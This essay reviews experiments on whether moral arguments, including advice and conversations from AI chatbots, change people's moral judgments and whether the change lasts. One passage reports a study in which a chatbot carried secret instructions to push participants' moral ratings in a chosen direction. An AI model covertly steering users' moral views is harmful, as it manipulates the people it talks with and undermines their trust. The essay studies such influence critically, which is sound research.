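The strong argument did better by 0.15 points without the delay and by 0.14 points with it. Neither argument strength, nor the delay, nor their interaction had a statistically significant effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall strength effect, roughly calculated from these figures, runs from about −0.2 to 0.5 points, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

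The result is more informative about the interaction between thinking time and argument strength. In the original study, two minutes of thought widened the gap between the strong and weak arguments by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. In the Czech sample the gap did not widen at all, and the same kind of calculation suggests that a widening of more than about 0.4 is unlikely. If thinking time does matter for students like these, it matters much less than the original study suggested.

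The second replication had 717 participants. This time the strong argument had a significant but very small advantage, which again was no larger among students who had time to think. Herec and colleagues conclude that the interaction either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the sample.

In their report on the first study, they suggest several ways the sample might matter. The Czech students found the behaviour much less acceptable than the original participants had, so they may have been less liberal and had firmer opinions about incest. The Harvard participants may have been better at the kind of reasoning the task required. The story may also have provoked such a strong reaction that students kept their first judgment and didn't use the two minutes to reflect. Some students may have been reluctant to call incest acceptable in a lecture hall, although the experimenters had asked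 them to sit apart and not look at each other's phones.

All of these explanations are possible, but the team proposed them after seeing the results and had not measured political views or reasoning ability. The suggestion about the two minutes is the most important for later experiments, because time to think does not guarantee elaboration, and a student could spend it waiting for the next screen. The team recommends asking participants to justify their answers, which would at least show whether they had thought about the argument.

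The low ratings are another problem. About 65 percent of the students in the first study chose 1 or 2, and only 11 percent chose 5 or higher. A strong argument could still have raised these ratings, but a weak one could hardly have lowered them. Since the theory predicts that careful readers will react against weak arguments, the story may have hidden part of the interaction. The team recommends a less controversial topic, partly because firm opinions are hard to change.

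The three studies suggest that argument strength has at most a small effect on how people judge Julie and Mark. But this is a single case, chosen because people readily condemn it, and the strong argument gives readers no positive reason to approve of what Julie and Mark did. Strength made more difference in the exam experiment and in Many Labs 3.

Some reports of failed replications concern a different experiment in the same paper. In Experiment 1, Paxton and colleagues found that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas if they first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People giving utilitarian answers were more willing to accept harm to one person for a better overall result. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two failed replications of the paper. Boyce and colleagues (2023) repeated Experiment 1,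 but FORRT doesn't specify which experiment Cova and colleagues (2018) repeated. Since Experiment 1 didn't vary the strength of any argument, failing to replicate it isn't evidence about whether people can tell good moral arguments from bad ones.

### Reasons against a decision already made

In the Julie and Mark experiments, people give only one judgment, after the argument. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons, and then choose again. Someone who first decided that Nora should keep the secret, for example, would read only reasons for keeping it, only reasons for telling, or both.

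People who saw only opposing reasons changed their decisions more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the differences were consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it, and the first decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably. Stanley and colleagues see this as motivated evaluation and think it partly explains why people rarely changed their minds.

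That may be right, but the ratings would look similar if people had chosen the option they thought had better reasons. The bias appeared regardless of how people said they had made the first decision, so it apparently wasn't confined to those who claimed to have thought it through, which counts against this second explanation. But people don't report very reliably on how they make decisions, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

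A choice between two options also misses small changes in opinion. A participant who goes from being certain that Nora should keep quiet to being only fairly sure still makes the same decision. Stanley and colleagues also could not measure the strength effect, because they compared reasons for different conclusions. People may keep their decisions whether the opposing arguments are good or bad, or mostly when they are bad.

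Moral judgments also change without any new argument. Participants in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those whose ratings changed between the first and second were more likely than others to change them again by the third. Only a small share of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after further thought or discussion. Researchers who measure judgments before and after an argument therefore need a comparison group that reads no argument, or they may credit the argument with changes that would have happened anyway.

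### Counterexamples and shared values

A moral argument can also work by presenting a case that conflicts with one of the reader's principles. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people who had strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to do what produces the best overall result. In a familiar dilemma of this kind, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. The participants' judgment about the dilemma they were given conflicted with the principle, and considering it made them less confident in the principle. The change lasted for hours.

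This looks like reasoning, because people noticed a conflict between two of their beliefs and revised one of them. Haidt could reply that they revised the general principle to fit their intuition about the case, as his model would lead us to expect. The experiment shows that moral opinions can respond to a relevant consideration after a short exposure. It doesn't show whether a bad counterexample, such as one that only seems to conflict with the principle, would have worked as well.

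Other evidence suggests that the content of an argument matters even when its conclusion and approximate length stay the same. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked 375 people for their opinions on nine moral issues before and after reading short arguments. For each position, they wrote one argument that appealed to care or fairness and another that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity. For example, one argument for banning pornography was that the business exploits women, and the other was that pornography is indecent and promotes sinful behaviour. The two arguments differed in length by 9 percent on average.

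Arguments from care and fairness shifted opinion among both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity shifted opinion only among conservatives. This fits what surveys find about the values each group endorses. A liberal who doesn't think sinfulness is a reason to ban anything has no reason to be persuaded by the second argument about pornography, so we should expect part of this pattern from people who weigh reasons. But words like "sin" and "loyalty" may also win readers' sympathy by suggesting that the writer is on their side. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the arguments differ in both their premises and their moral vocabulary.

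### A lesson on eating meat

The best evidence that moral teaching can change behavior comes from philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article on the assigned topic and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. Students could also watch a related video.

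Afterwards, 43 percent of the students in the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity group, according to a summary by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019). The groups' answers to the other ethical questions did not differ, which makes it less likely that the lesson simply put students in a more moral mood. Some may still have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted.

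To get around this problem, the researchers looked at 5,981 food purchases that 476 students made with their campus dining cards. The students didn't know that anyone was studying their meals. In the charity group, 52 percent of purchases included meat both before and after the class. In the meat group, the share fell from 52 to 45 percent. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) reports a similar later study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues with 730 students in three classes, half of whom also watched a video with factory-farm footage.

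This change is much more impressive than any in the Julie and Mark experiments, but the topic helps to explain it. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the team chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are varied and unstable. A difference between groups was also easier to find, because students in the meat group had studied the issue and students in the charity group had not, whereas everyone in the Julie and Mark experiments read an argument for the same side.

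In Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, co-author Bradford Cokelet takes the first meat study as evidence that "reason can be in the driver's seat for some people". The students did encounter serious arguments, but they also spent 50 minutes discussing meat with classmates and a teaching assistant, and some watched a video. They could have changed because of the arguments, social pressure, or pity for the animals. To find out how much the quality of the reasoning mattered, the researchers would have needed another group that took an equally engaging class built on bad arguments.

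### Does reasoning change moral opinion at all?

In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) suggest that short experiments haven't tested moral reasoning fairly, because examining an argument takes time and effort. They followed 137 students through an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and compared them with 62 students who didn't take it. Both groups rated a set of controversial practices, including abortion, eating meat and the death penalty, at the beginning and end of the semester.

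On average, the philosophy students' ratings changed by about a quarter of a point more than the control group's, out of a possible six points. Their self-reported reliance on deliberation also rose, and their self-reported reliance on intuition fell. The decline in reliance on intuition was associated with changes of opinion. The increase in deliberation was associated with greater confidence but didn't predict changes of opinion.

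Oktar and colleagues conclude that arguments can change moral opinions by leading people to discount their intuitions. The strong argument about Julie and Mark likewise gives readers a reason to distrust their disgust. If the conclusion is correct, Haidt is right that intuition is central to moral judgment but underestimates how far reasons can undermine it. However, the students had chosen their own courses, and the study measured deliberation by asking them how they had reached a judgment. Someone may also deliberate a good deal before they stop trusting an intuition.

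The philosophers Paul Rehren and Charlie Blunden (2024) are more sceptical. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, they conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They cite a systematic review in which most studies that encouraged or inhibited reflection found no significant effect on moral judgment. A meta-analysis of the largest group of those studies, after correcting for publication bias, found no evidence that reflection makes people more favourable to sacrificing one person for a better overall result.

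Most of that research used trolley problems, in which people decide whether to kill one person to save several, to test whether reflection pushes people toward utilitarian answers. A person can reflect well and reach either answer, so finding no average shift doesn't show that reflection is useless. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) describes three experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but had an inconsistent effect on their sensitivity to costs and benefits. A study that only counted utilitarian answers could easily miss effects like these.

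Rehren and Blunden grant that even small effects could add up to a real change of mind if people reason about an issue repeatedly and each change lasts. But they know of no research that has followed people long enough to show whether changes caused by moral reasoning usually persist.

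## Taking away or spoiling the reasons in an AI's moral advice

A simple way to test whether people respond to an AI's moral reasons is to remove them and keep the recommendation. If the advice works just as well, the reasons probably had little effect. An experimenter can also replace the reasons with nonsense and see whether readers notice. Two teams have run experiments of this kind. In both, recommendations without reasons worked about as well as those with them, but only one experiment was precise enough to rule out a sizeable benefit from the reasons.

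### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

The first of these experiments built on an earlier one, reported in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed its answers to Americans who had to judge one of two trolley problems. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

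The advice affected judgments in both versions, and it had about the same effect when the team attributed it to "a moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. Since the team had assigned the advice at random, the groups should have held similar views beforehand, so many of these people must have underestimated how much the advice influenced them.

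ChatGPT's answers all contained arguments, so this study couldn't show whether the arguments mattered. The same team tested that in May 2023 and reported the results in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), which a journal published in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They used only the bridge version and took two of the December answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against. Each had one sentence with a clear recommendation and several sentences arguing for it. Half the participants read the whole answer, and half read only the recommendation. The team again attributed the text either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor, which made eight conditions.

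The table shows the percentage of the 1,269 participants in the analysis who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser | Argument | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT | Cut | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Kept | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor | Cut | 78 | 19 | 59 |

For both advisers, the gap was slightly larger without the argument, though these differences were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these percentages, averaging over the two advisers, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −16 to +3 points for the argument's effect on the gap. So ChatGPT's reasons probably added no more than a few points to an effect of over 50.

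The argued answers were also longer than the bare ones, a cue that should have made them more persuasive, so length doesn't easily explain why the argument failed to help. But cutting the argument also made the recommendation easier to notice, which could have cancelled out a real benefit of the reasons.

### How large was the effect of the advice?

Opposite recommendations led to different judgments in this experiment, but every participant read advice, so we can't tell how far each recommendation moved people. Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger when nobody advises them, so the advice to push probably accounts for most of the difference.

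The way Krügel and colleagues selected their participants may also have inflated the gap. They asked participants to name their adviser and recall the advice, and dropped anyone who got either answer wrong. Similar questions in the 2023 study removed 59 percent of the sample, leaving 767 of 1,851 people. The team had announced the exclusion rule in advance, and it's reasonable to want participants who have read the advice, but asking these questions after participants had given their judgment is a problem.

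Suppose a hundred people in each group skim past the advice, and 30 of each hundred approve of pushing. When asked about the advice, they guess that it agreed with them. In the group advised to push, only the 30 who approve will guess correctly and stay in the study. In the group advised not to push, only the 70 who disapprove will stay. All the skimmers who remain will seem to have followed advice they never read.

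We don't know how many participants did this. Guessing of this kind should leave more people in the group advised not to push, but that group was smaller (588 people against 681), which is some evidence against it. The problem should also affect argued and bare advice about equally, so it matters more for the size of the gap than for the comparison between the two kinds of advice.

A Japanese study, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), gives a stronger reason to doubt that advice always has such a large effect. Ikeda randomly assigned 1,814 people to read advice from GPT-4 about one of four decisions, including the switch and bridge problems. The advice always included reasons. A separate group of 111 people had answered the same questions without advice in a survey a few weeks earlier.

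Among people who received no advice, 50.5 percent approved of the sacrifice in the switch problem and 22.5 percent in the bridge problem. Advice shifted opinion toward what it recommended in the switch problem but had no detectable effect in the bridge problem (p = 0.306). The published test result implies that approval in the bridge problem differed by at most about 10 points between people advised to push and people advised not to. In the American experiment, the gap was 43 points when ChatGPT gave reasons for its advice.

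Ikeda says this result became clear only because the study had a group that received no advice. But a gap of 43 points between opposite recommendations would have been obvious without such a group, so the two studies must differ for another reason. Ikeda suggests that Japanese readers may be particularly hard to argue out of their aversion to pushing someone to his death. Differences in exclusions could also explain the results, because Ikeda analysed everyone who took part, including people who may have paid no attention to the advice.

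### A promise to an uncle

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used ordinary conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than extreme dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to show what the seller should do, and the researchers scored their answers from −50 (take the $300) to 50 (keep the promise).

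Their first two studies tested whether it matters who gives the advice. In Study 1, 189 people in Britain considered six such conflicts and read four sentences of advice on each, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy. Judgments were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The supposed source of the advice made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot.

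In Study 2, 490 people first judged a dilemma and then tried out an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o instructed to give either good or bad advice. The bad version told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant in the workspace. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice from Study 1 on the original dilemma, and participants judged it again.

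Before that last piece of advice, people who had used the bad version rated its quality 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than the others rated the good version. Yet the advice moved both groups by about the same amount. The effect was about 24 points among people who had used the good version, and the published standard error suggests that a bad record reduced it by 5 points at most. This is an odd result if people defer to advisers they have learned to trust. They may have weighed the reasons, or they may have been willing to defer to anything that read like normal advice.

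Study 3 was meant to separate these possibilities. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, which always ended by recommending the selfish option. One group read the reasons from the earlier studies. In the laptop case, these were that $300 was a fair market price, that the extra $100 could go towards future upgrades or education, and that the uncle would probably understand. Another group read a plain recommendation to sell for more, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. The last group read that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, that aliens were watching and might reward a shrewd seller by abducting him, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the higher price.

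People who read the plain recommendation moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, which AdviceAI had recommended. Those who read the good reasons moved about 10 points towards it, going by the averages that Landes and colleagues report for the two groups together, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Those who read the absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from it.

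Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the recommendation and were not persuaded by the reasons, but their data are too imprecise to show this. A rough 95 percent interval for the extra effect of good reasons, calculated from their published statistics, runs from −1 to +7 points. The reasons may therefore have added nothing, or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

The study was too small to settle this. Landes and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final judgments, or about 9 points on their slider, but the plain recommendation moved people only 7 points. Their analysis of how far each person moved was more sensitive, but it would still usually have missed a real benefit of 3 points. The footbridge experiment is much better evidence that reasons add little, even though Landes and colleagues took more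 care over the length of their texts.

The reasons meant to be good were also mediocre. They hardly mention the promise, which is the main reason not to take the $300, and the claim that the uncle will understand is a guess. In Study 1, people who read the selfish advice rated its quality 39 out of 100 on average, while those who read the altruistic advice rated it 79. Landes and colleagues used the selfish advice in Study 3 because it had moved people further in Study 2. That made sense if they wanted a large effect to work with, but it means they compared no reasons with mediocre ones. A better argument might have had more effect, for example that the seller needs the money for this month's rent and the uncle has already said he doesn't mind.

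Both experiments used models that are now old. Current models can probably write better arguments, so the findings about reasons may go out of date sooner than the findings about bare recommendations.

### Noticing good reasons without moving further

In both experiments, people noticed the reasons. Participants in the footbridge experiment rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice on a scale from 0 to 6, with an average of 3.95 when it included the argument and 3.29 when it didn't. In the laptop experiment, participants who read AdviceAI's reasons agreed more strongly that it had backed up its recommendation with good reasons, and reported more rethinking. But their judgments didn't shift measurably more than those of participants who read no reasons.

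Researchers therefore can't find out whether an argument persuades people by asking them how good it is, and asking whether it made them reconsider isn't much better. A company that tested its chatbot's moral advice only with ratings might conclude that the reasons had persuaded users, when the recommendation alone would have changed their judgments nearly as much.

In the laptop experiment, though, the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. If good reasons did move people 3 points further, those who reported more rethinking were partly right. The footbridge result is harder to explain this way, because the argument there made the advice more plausible but, if anything, slightly less effective.

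### Does the advice only have to seem good enough?

Landes and colleagues suggest that people give moral advice a quick check and follow it if it "seems good enough". They compare this to how people use AI for computer code or an awkward email. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula may paste in the chatbot's answer if nothing looks obviously wrong, without working out why it should be right. On this account, people defer to the recommendation unless something in the text puts them off.

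A plain recommendation passes this check, and so does one with mediocre reasons, but one that appeals to fortune-telling squirrels fails. The check also explains why AdviceAI's earlier nonsense did so little harm in Study 2, because people were checking the answer in front of them rather than the adviser's record.

The account doesn't explain why absurd reasons moved people away from the advice, since a reader who dismisses advice should keep her original view. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and say it should be interpreted cautiously. People may have reasonably inferred that if a chatbot that had just given good advice on other problems could find no better reason for breaking a promise than that aliens would like it, there might not be much to be said for breaking it. They may also have wanted to avoid appearing to agree with absurd reasons.

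Some of the movement may also have been ordinary drift in people's moral judgments. Study 3 couldn't measure this drift because it had no group that judged the dilemma twice without reading anything in between. If people tend to become more loyal to the uncle when they reconsider the case, the plain recommendation had a larger effect than the 7 points measured, and the absurd reasons had a smaller effect than measured. The comparison between good reasons and no reasons would stay the same.

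### A way out of a hard choice

Krügel and colleagues explain their results differently. They think that moral dilemmas distress people, so people take any advice that gets them out of the choice and justify it to themselves afterwards. As evidence, they point out that among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible (4.31) than those who thought the same text came from a moral advisor (3.79), although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues infer that these people couldn't tell themselves they had followed a respected advisor, so they decided that the advice must have been sensible.

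The inference is weak because it compares only people who followed the advice. People who don't think much of ChatGPT as a moral authority are more likely to follow its advice if they find it plausible, so its followers should give higher plausibility ratings even if nobody is rationalising. Among all participants who read an argument, the average ratings were much closer, at 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral advisor. The published abstract of *Justification optional* is also more tentative than the preprint and says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

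Four studies from Germany give some support to the idea. In the dissertation that reports them, *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) argues that moral advice works mainly as a peripheral cue, because it lets a person facing a dilemma replace the task of balancing irreconcilable principles with the easier question of whether to follow the advice. In the first study, 1,168 people, mostly students, decided nine dilemmas after reading advice from an AI, advice from a human expert, or none. Advice made the hardest dilemmas feel easier, and it made people feel less responsible for their decisions in some of the milder ones.

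Ikeda found that people who generally worry about making the wrong decision changed their answers more after advice, whether from an expert or ChatGPT, and that trust in AI made no detectable difference. This also fits the idea that advice brings relief. But Ikeda measured change by asking participants what they would have answered without the advice, and the 2023 study suggests that people are bad at answering that question.

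The main problem with the escape account is that people followed one kind of advice more than another. In Wolff's first study, advice to respect a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, reliably moved people towards following it, while advice to produce the best overall result had little effect. Someone who only wanted to avoid the decision would have accepted either. The laptop case is another problem, because advice moved people there too, and it's hard to believe that a hypothetical $100 caused anyone much anguish.

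The same finding counts against Wolff's view that readers use advice as a simple cue. If people responded only to the fact that a recommendation was made, its direction shouldn't matter so much. Wolff replies that advice in line with common moral norms reminds people of what they already think they ought to do. That is plausible, but it means people respond to the content of the advice as well as to the fact that someone gave it. In Wolff's third study, an AI and a human advised participants at the same time. When the two disagreed, people's choices depended on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, not on which adviser gave it.

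Wolff also claims that adding more argument did not make advice more persuasive and sometimes made it less so. But the claim rests on comparing advice to produce the best result with advice to follow a rule, and people may have disliked the first conclusion more. The studies did not compare longer and shorter arguments for the same conclusion. Every piece of advice in the first study came with a short explanation, so there was no bare recommendation to compare it with. Wolff acknowledges that none of the studies varied or measured participants' mental load, which a test of the cue explanation would need to do.

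### Reasons that readers supply themselves

Another possibility is that people who read a bare recommendation were persuaded by reasons they thought of themselves. Such reasons are easy to find in these dilemmas. Anyone who has just read the footbridge problem knows that pushing the stranger would kill one person and save five. An argument for pushing would almost have to repeat this, so it isn't surprising that removing the argument made little difference.

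The laptop text without reasons comes even closer to including one. After the recommendation, it restates that the uncle has offered $200 and that the laptop could sell online for $300. A participant who reads this and thinks "a hundred dollars is quite a lot" has found the main reason for the selfish option on her own. Landes and colleagues treat her change of mind as deference because the text gave her no new reasons, but she may have reconsidered a reason she had dismissed too quickly.

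Some evidence counts against this. Participants said the good reasons raised more considerations they hadn't thought of before, so the reasons weren't all obvious. Yet people who read them didn't move measurably further. But the considerations could have been new without being important. For example, few people would break a promise to an uncle so that they could afford a better laptop later.

To tell whether readers are deferring to an AI or supplying the reasons themselves, an experimenter needs a case in which the best reason isn't obvious. Suppose an AI advises the seller not to let his uncle have the laptop, and the reason is that the manufacturer has recalled this model because its battery can catch fire. Participants who read only the recommendation couldn't work this out. If the recommendation alone moved participants as much as the full explanation did, they would almost certainly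 be deferring. If the explanation moved them much more, reasons would matter, and the earlier experiments would have missed this because their readers already had the reasons.

For now, the two experiments are about equally consistent with readers deferring to the AI after a quick check and with readers supplying their own reasons for its advice. The difference matters when someone has a real decision to make. Readers who defer will follow the AI just as readily when there is no good reason for its advice, so long as nothing in the answer looks wrong. Looking for their own reasons would give them some protection, because sometimes they won't find any.

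### Doing what the experiment seems to want

Participants may also have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who judges a dilemma, reads an AI's advice and then judges the dilemma again can easily guess what the study is about. If she wants to oblige the researchers, she only needs to know what the AI recommended, so its reasons wouldn't matter. But if the reasons are absurd, she might suspect that the study is testing whether she is gullible, and she would then want to show that she isn't.

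Landes and colleagues took some precautions against this. They told participants that they were rating AdviceAI's answers to help the team improve it, and in Study 2 they mixed the key dilemma with five others at the start. Participants in Study 3 also mostly said that the advice hadn't affected their answer, which we wouldn't expect from people who were knowingly going along with it. The footbridge participants had fewer distractions, since they read one dilemma and one piece of advice, then gave one judgment.

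If demand effects were strong, though, they should have appeared in the other studies too. Ikeda's participants also read a recommendation immediately before judging the footbridge case, and it had no detectable effect on them. Wolff's participants mostly ignored advice to choose the option with the best overall result. People in online studies are evidently willing to disregard an adviser when they dislike what it recommends. Demand effects may explain part of the shift in the footbridge and laptop experiments, but probably not most of it.

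### Obvious nonsense and subtle mistakes

People's responses to the absurd reasons in Study 3 show that they read the advice, but tell us very little about whether they can distinguish a good moral argument from a bad one. A reader can see at a glance that something is wrong with an argument about sentient laptops, without asking whether the premises support the conclusion.

A flawed argument would be harder to catch if it used one word in two senses, as in "The laptop belongs to you, and people are free to sell what belongs to them, so you are free to sell it to whoever offers the most." In the premise, "free" means that the law lets an owner sell his property. In the conclusion, it means that the seller has no obligation to anyone, which is false because he has promised the laptop to his uncle. The argument sounds reasonable, with no bizarre claims and no gap that a hurried reader would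 notice.

If people only check that advice seems good enough, this argument should persuade them about as well as a sound one. It might also persuade people who supply their own reasons, since they could think of the extra $100 and forget the word "free". Only readers who followed the argument itself would find it less convincing. There may not be many such readers, as the Nijmegen study suggests, because its students hardly ever mentioned the planted flaws in arguments about an exam. But those students were judging a university policy rather than a broken promise, and neither Krügel and colleagues nor Landes and colleagues gave anyone a moral argument with a flaw of this kind.

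## Conversations with an AI and whether the change lasts

In the footbridge and laptop experiments, people gave their judgments right after reading the AI's advice. Some may have gone along with it at first and soon returned to their old opinion. Two teams have since had people talk with a chatbot and then asked for their judgments again two weeks later, by which time anyone who was only going along with the chatbot should have changed back.

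### Why lasting change looks like careful thought

Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions formed by weighing reasons to last longer, but a lasting change does not prove that the person weighed the reasons. Persistence is evidence of careful thought only to the extent that it is more likely after careful thought than after reliance on cues, and poorly supported opinions often last too. Erber, Hodges and Wilson point out that attitudes can persist for decades, and that prejudiced and racist opinions are notoriously resistant to change.

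Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot, decides that Nora should tell Dan's brother, and still thinks so two weeks later. Her view may have lasted because she thought hard about the risk of drowning. But it may also have lasted because she remembers only that she settled the question, because she told a friend her view and doesn't want to back down, or because she has never heard anyone argue for keeping the secret.

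Evidence for the link between thinking and durability is also mixed. In a thesis on resistance to persuasion, Lindenberger found no clear evidence for separate effects of how much people think and how much they believe they have thought, though the experiments may not have changed either one enough. Another thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, measured attitudes up to 18 weeks after conversations with an AI. People with vivid memories of the conversation changed their attitudes more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. Careful thought may still have caused the change, since Petty and Cacioppo think a reader's own thoughts matter more than what she remembers of the text. But an attitude change can last even if people don't accurately remember the reasons for it.

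Someone can also think carefully about a flawed argument and miss the flaw. To test whether lasting change depends on argument strength, an experimenter would have to give some people strong arguments and others weak ones for the same conclusion. Neither of the two-week studies did this.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a teacher hit a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. Participants spoke aloud in Chinese and the chatbot replied in text. The experimenter told them she could not understand Chinese, so that they could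 speak freely.

For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating considerations, such as the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating ones, such as foreseeable harm. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, a neutral chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

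| Scenarios | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third measurements. They suggest the effects lasted because a chatbot can tailor its arguments and make them more compelling. This again infers the quality of the arguments from their effect. They compare their result with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days, but hearing an opinion is very different from discussing a case for five minutes. A five-minute discussion with a human might have had an equally lasting effect.

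Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because people can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it no more convincing than another. It's also unclear what participants meant when they called a chatbot convincing about cats and dogs.

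A more serious problem is regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, so an unusually high or low rating will tend to be followed by a more typical one, even if the person's opinion hasn't changed. Suppose a woman usually rates the teacher between 5 and 7. If she happens to choose 7 the first time, she will probably choose a lower number the next time. Unless their first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where their ratings would have tended to go anyway.

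The flat average for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out. Those scenarios included both high and low first ratings, so the average could stay near 5.5 even if the high ratings fell and the low ones rose.

Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral scenarios into those with first ratings above 5 and those with first ratings below 5, and compared each set with the scenarios that had started on the same side. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had moved reliably only in the scenarios the persuasive chatbot discussed. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, but the neutral chatbot never mentioned the scenarios, so some participants may have changed their ratings because they spent five minutes thinking about the case, whichever side the chatbot took.

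The check on the lasting effect is much weaker. It compares the second rating with the third, when it should compare the first with the third. Between those two later ratings, scores for the neutral scenarios that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while scores for those in which the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the neutral scores were falling toward the leniency scores, so at least part of the difference the chatbot had made was disappearing. For strictness, the corresponding comparison was not significant. It is therefore unclear how much of the chatbot's effect remained after two weeks.

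### Twenty dilemmas with a model that has a fixed outlook

Choosing the direction of persuasion at random avoids this problem. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarian principles. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

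In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, so a utilitarian would accept it and a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten, the benefits are too small to outweigh the harm, so both would reject it. Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to calculate two scores from each person's answers. The utilitarian score, U, is the share of harmful acts the person rejects when the benefits are small minus the share they reject when the benefits are large. The deontological score is the share they reject when the benefits are large, divided by 1 − U. For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and six of the ten with large benefits has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a deontological score of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

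Each chatbot raised the score for its own outlook. On a standardised scale, where 0 is the average for the whole study, the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores from −0.23 to 0.60, and they were at 0.37 two weeks later. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores from −0.24 to 0.60, and they were at 0.44 two weeks later. So people kept roughly 70 to 80 percent of the change. Only the decline in the deontological score was statistically significant, and Lyu and colleagues infer that utilitarian influence is more stable. But the difference between the two declines, 0.23 and 0.16, is too small to support that conclusion.

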